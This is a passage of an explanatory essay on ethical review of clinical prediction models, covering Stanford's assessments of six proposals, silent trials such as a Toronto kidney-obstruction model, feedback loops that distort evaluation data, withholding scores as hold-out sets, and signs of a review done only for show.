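The later monitoring plan addresses only some of these concerns. It assigns people to track the model's use and includes counts of catheterizations, stress tests and heart operations. It also breaks down the model's predictions by age, race, sex and ethnicity. But it does not break down the share of patients who are contacted or who complete the test, so the hospital could miss a gap between groups that arises after the model flags patients. The sample size was still "TBD", and the plan has no measure of unintended uses.

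### What decided the six Stanford cases

Callahan and colleagues report first-stage assessments of six proposals. Two advanced to implementation.

| Proposal | Patients a year | Projected to pay for itself | Ethical concern | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for peripheral arterial disease | About 1,400 | Yes | Patients mostly white, despite the aim of helping others | Advanced |
| Improving inpatient documentation and billing codes | About 35,000 | Yes | Higher bills for patients | Advanced |
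| Estimating coronary calcium from CT scans | About 5,800 | Yes | Unclear who manages the result; patients largely white | Did not advance; no reason given |
| Avoiding emergency visits by cancer patients | About 700 | No | Trained on patients who came to the emergency department, so may favor those who readily seek care | Did not advance: nurses too costly for so few patients |
| Finding heart attacks in the emergency department | About 150 | No | Other patients might lose access to electrocardiograms | Did not advance: too few patients for the cost |
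| Identifying sepsis acquired in hospital | About 2,700 | No | Not tested in a clinical setting; meaning of "safety testing" unclear | Did not advance: cost of missed cases too high relative to the benefit |

None of the reasons given for holding a proposal back was ethical. Of the six proposals, the two that advanced were both expected to pay for themselves, and none of the three that needed outside money advanced. This pattern could be due to chance, since two proposals picked at random from the six would both have been self-supporting one time in five. The stated reasons are therefore stronger evidence than the pattern.

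Even the recommendation to proceed with the artery model came with three comments, two about profitability and one about whether enough non-white, non-male patients would take part.

Callahan and colleagues describe a "worthy project" as one that should benefit many patients, is financially sustainable, and raises ethical concerns that the hospital can monitor or fix by changing the workflow. By that description, an ethical concern rules out a project only if nobody can find a way to manage it. They add that a project need not pay for itself if the hospital acknowledges the extra cost and budgets for it.

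Cost is a legitimate ethical consideration. Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $200,000 to build one model into a workflow, and a hospital that spends this money on 150 patients cannot spend it on others. But the number of patients is a poor measure of benefit. Faster treatment for 150 people having heart attacks could do more good than earlier diagnosis for 1,400 people with narrowed leg arteries, many of whom have no symptoms.

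Projected income can also be part of the ethical problem. The documentation tool might pay for itself partly by raising bills, which is what worried the ethics assessors. A committee should therefore ask where the money comes from before it counts sustainability in a proposal's favor.

### What a silent trial can settle

Several of these questions need local evidence, and a silent trial can supply some of it. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model uses ultrasound images of infants with a swollen kidney to predict which kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. The researchers measured its performance by the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen case above a randomly chosen non-case. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

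The model's AUC was 0.90 on past records but 0.50 in the silent trial, where it flagged every kidney at the chosen threshold. The researchers first suspected that differences in the patients' ages and in which kidney was affected had caused the drop, but adjusting for these barely helped. Most of the drop came from a change in file format, from JPEG for the training images to PNG for the new ones. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to about 0.85.

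The researchers had used the first trial's data to repair the model, so they needed new patients to test the repair. A second silent trial gave an AUC of about 0.91. A hospital that changes a model after a silent trial should also run another one on new patients, or it will be testing the model on the cases used to correct it.

The second trial also shows how little a silent trial can reveal about small groups. The model found all six obstructed kidneys in girls, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 61% to 100%.

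A silent trial can also test the choice of threshold and some of the practical arrangements, as *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) points out. At the artery clinic, the trial could count how many patients the model flags each week, as well as measure sensitivity in each group.

A trial that hides the model's output from the people giving care cannot show what they would do with it. The clinic would not learn whether patients answer the phone, whether doctors start to dismiss leg pain in unflagged patients, or whether anyone's health improves. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, only a study that shows staff the output can reveal whether it changes their behavior or patients' outcomes.

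Hospitals often learn less from silent trials than they could. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 trials published from 2015 to 2025. The great majority reported technical measures such as the AUC, but far fewer checked the outputs against the actual clinical condition of patients on site. The trials also reported relatively little about the views of the people affected or how staff would interact with the tool. No formal guidelines exist for silent trials. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write some, wants the trials to become mandatory, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

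After a silent trial, the hospital still needs a careful live test. *A questionnaire-based model to prioritize additional support during HIV testing encounters* outlines one possible sequence, in which the model runs silently at several services for 6 to 12 months, then randomly chosen services use the score for about a year while the others do not. The researchers would set the stopping rules before recruiting anyone.

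### How a model distorts the data used to judge it

Once staff act on a model's output, its later results can make it look better or worse than it is.

Suppose the artery clinic's doctors would find 30% of cases within a year without the model. In a silent trial, the records would then contain 138 diagnoses among the 460 ill patients the model flagged and 42 among the 140 it missed. Sensitivity calculated from those diagnoses is 138 of 180, or 76.7%, which is correct. After launch, the clinic tests everyone the model flags. If the test is accurate and everyone comes, the records will contain 460 diagnoses among flagged patients and still 42 among the others. Apparent sensitivity rises to 92%, although the model has not changed and still misses 140 ill patients.

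Preventive treatment has the opposite effect, as with QRISK3 and statins. Suppose 200 patients each have a 20% risk of a heart attack, so 40 would have one. Doctors treat them all and prevent ten. The records now show 30 heart attacks, a rate of 15%. If developers retrain the model on these records, it will predict a 15% risk for similar patients. If the threshold for treatment is 18%, doctors will not treat those patients, and their heart attack rate will return to 20%.

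The most troubling case is a prediction that makes itself come true. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital denies ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, and the model puts people who have had stem-cell transplants in that group. More of them may die without it, and their deaths will seem to confirm the prediction. If the treatment improves, nobody will find out that it could now save such patients. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) indicate in the title of their paper, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, that this can happen even when a model is accurate.

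### Withholding scores to get clean data

One remedy is a hold-out set, a group of patients whose doctors do not receive the model's scores. The doctors can still give these patients any treatment they think right, so developers can use the patients' records to see what happens without the model and to retrain it.

Chislett and colleagues present the ethical case for withholding scores from a fairly small group of patients so that everyone else's stay accurate. A model becomes less accurate as patients and medicine change unless developers update it, but if they use data distorted by the treatments its scores prompted, the harm can grow with each update. The alternative is to correct for those treatments mathematically, which requires records of every action a score prompted. Few health systems keep such records.

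The case against withholding scores is that a doctor owes each patient the best available care. Randomized trials usually rest on equipoise, meaning genuine uncertainty among experts about which option is better, but Chislett and colleagues explain why that defense is hard to use here. Withholding scores that are known to help deprives patients of a benefit, and a hospital has no reason to use a model whose scores do not help. A patient who learns that a score was withheld may also feel deceived.

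Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices but gives a biased sample, because some groups volunteer more than others. The retrained model may then work worse for people who did not volunteer. Choosing whole clinics at random gives patients at the same clinic the same care, but makes care depend on where people live.

Chislett and colleagues contrast SPARRA, which estimates the risk that a person in Scotland will need an emergency admission within a year, with Epic's sepsis model. A family doctor weighs the SPARRA score alongside much other information, so withholding it probably does little immediate harm. SPARRA also has the problem of distorted data. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that family doctors could already see and act on the third version's scores when developers prepared the fourth. With the sepsis model, a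 delay of minutes can matter and patients may be too ill to consent, so Chislett and colleagues reject withholding its scores, with or without consent.

The artery model is closer to SPARRA, but the harm is still considerable. If the clinic withheld scores for a random 1,000 patients, 46 ill patients whom the model would have flagged would get no call. Their doctors might find 14 of them anyway, leaving 32 with a later diagnosis. The clinic would get records of only 60 ill patients, too few to retrain a model, and most of them would be undiagnosed. A single clinic therefore has little justification for a hold-out set, though a vendor or a group of hospitals might be able to justify one.

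The best time to compare patients with and without the model is at launch, when there may be real equipoise because nobody knows whether the model helps. Stanford planned to do this with its artery model by contacting only alternate patients. If the early results were good, the hospital could switch to a staggered design that would eventually include everyone. Patients in the comparison group would be ineligible for at least 18 months, though the planners put a question mark next to that figure.

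This is hard to defend because the hospital would have those patients' high scores and not act on them. A shortage of appointments makes it easier to justify. The invented clinic needs more than a year to test everyone it flags, so some patients must wait whatever it does. It could call those at highest risk first and draw lots for the order of the rest. Nobody would lose an appointment that the clinic could have provided, though the clinic would learn nothing from the comparison about the highest-risk patients. If the clinic had enough appointments for everyone, it would need a research board's approval, and probably the patients' consent, to hold some of them back.

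### Whether ethical review works

Callahan and colleagues, HEAL-AI and Char describe how Stanford reviews its models, but they report no study of whether proposers followed the recommendations or whether the reviews reduced harm to patients. The case for ethical review therefore rests on argument and on accounts from people involved in it.

Those accounts are favorable. Stanford Health Policy's *STAT Features Stanford’s Ethical Assessment Lab for AI in Health Care* quotes the news outlet STAT as saying that patients were "reshaping tech decisions" on alert fatigue, missed diagnoses and overnight blood draws. The summary does not name a model that the hospital changed or refused as a result. The artery model's monitoring plan is stronger evidence because it covers several of the ethics assessors' concerns, although its planners might have counted heart procedures without being asked.

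One hospital could not easily measure whether ethical review reduces harm. Suppose 30% of models cause a serious problem in their first year without review, and 15% do with it. A study would need about 120 models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 12 models a year, one hospital would need 20 years. A network of hospitals could do it sooner by introducing reviews at different sites in random order.

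A hospital can still find out whether anyone acts on its reviews. It can list each recommendation with the person responsible and the agreed date, and ask someone outside the project to check the list a year later. The same person can note any problems that the reviewers had not predicted. This would not prove that review prevents harm, but if proposers carried out only a tenth of the recommendations, the hospital would know that its reviews were achieving little.

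### Signs of a review done only for show

Anyone judging a finished review can look for these signs:

- The report would still make sense if another model's name replaced this one's.
- The reviewers spoke only to people who wanted the model.
- Every concern leads to "monitoring", with no result that would stop the model.
- The launch date was fixed before the review began and no finding could move it.
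- None of the recommendations would cost the proposers money, time or patients.
- The date for checking a condition has passed and nobody can produce the figures.
- Patients gave their views, but nobody recorded what the hospital did about them.

The last sign is a patient panel whose views no part of the organization has to receive and act on. This is easy to miss because having a panel looks like good practice. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* warns that participation can become "consultative rather than consequential" under these conditions. A reviewer can check by choosing one patient's objection and asking to see the reply.

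One or two of these signs do not prove bad faith. Stanford's assessors, for example, spoke only to the design leads and drew many of their concerns from other areas of health care. But they recorded both limitations where the committee could read them, which reviewers have little reason to do if the review is only for show.
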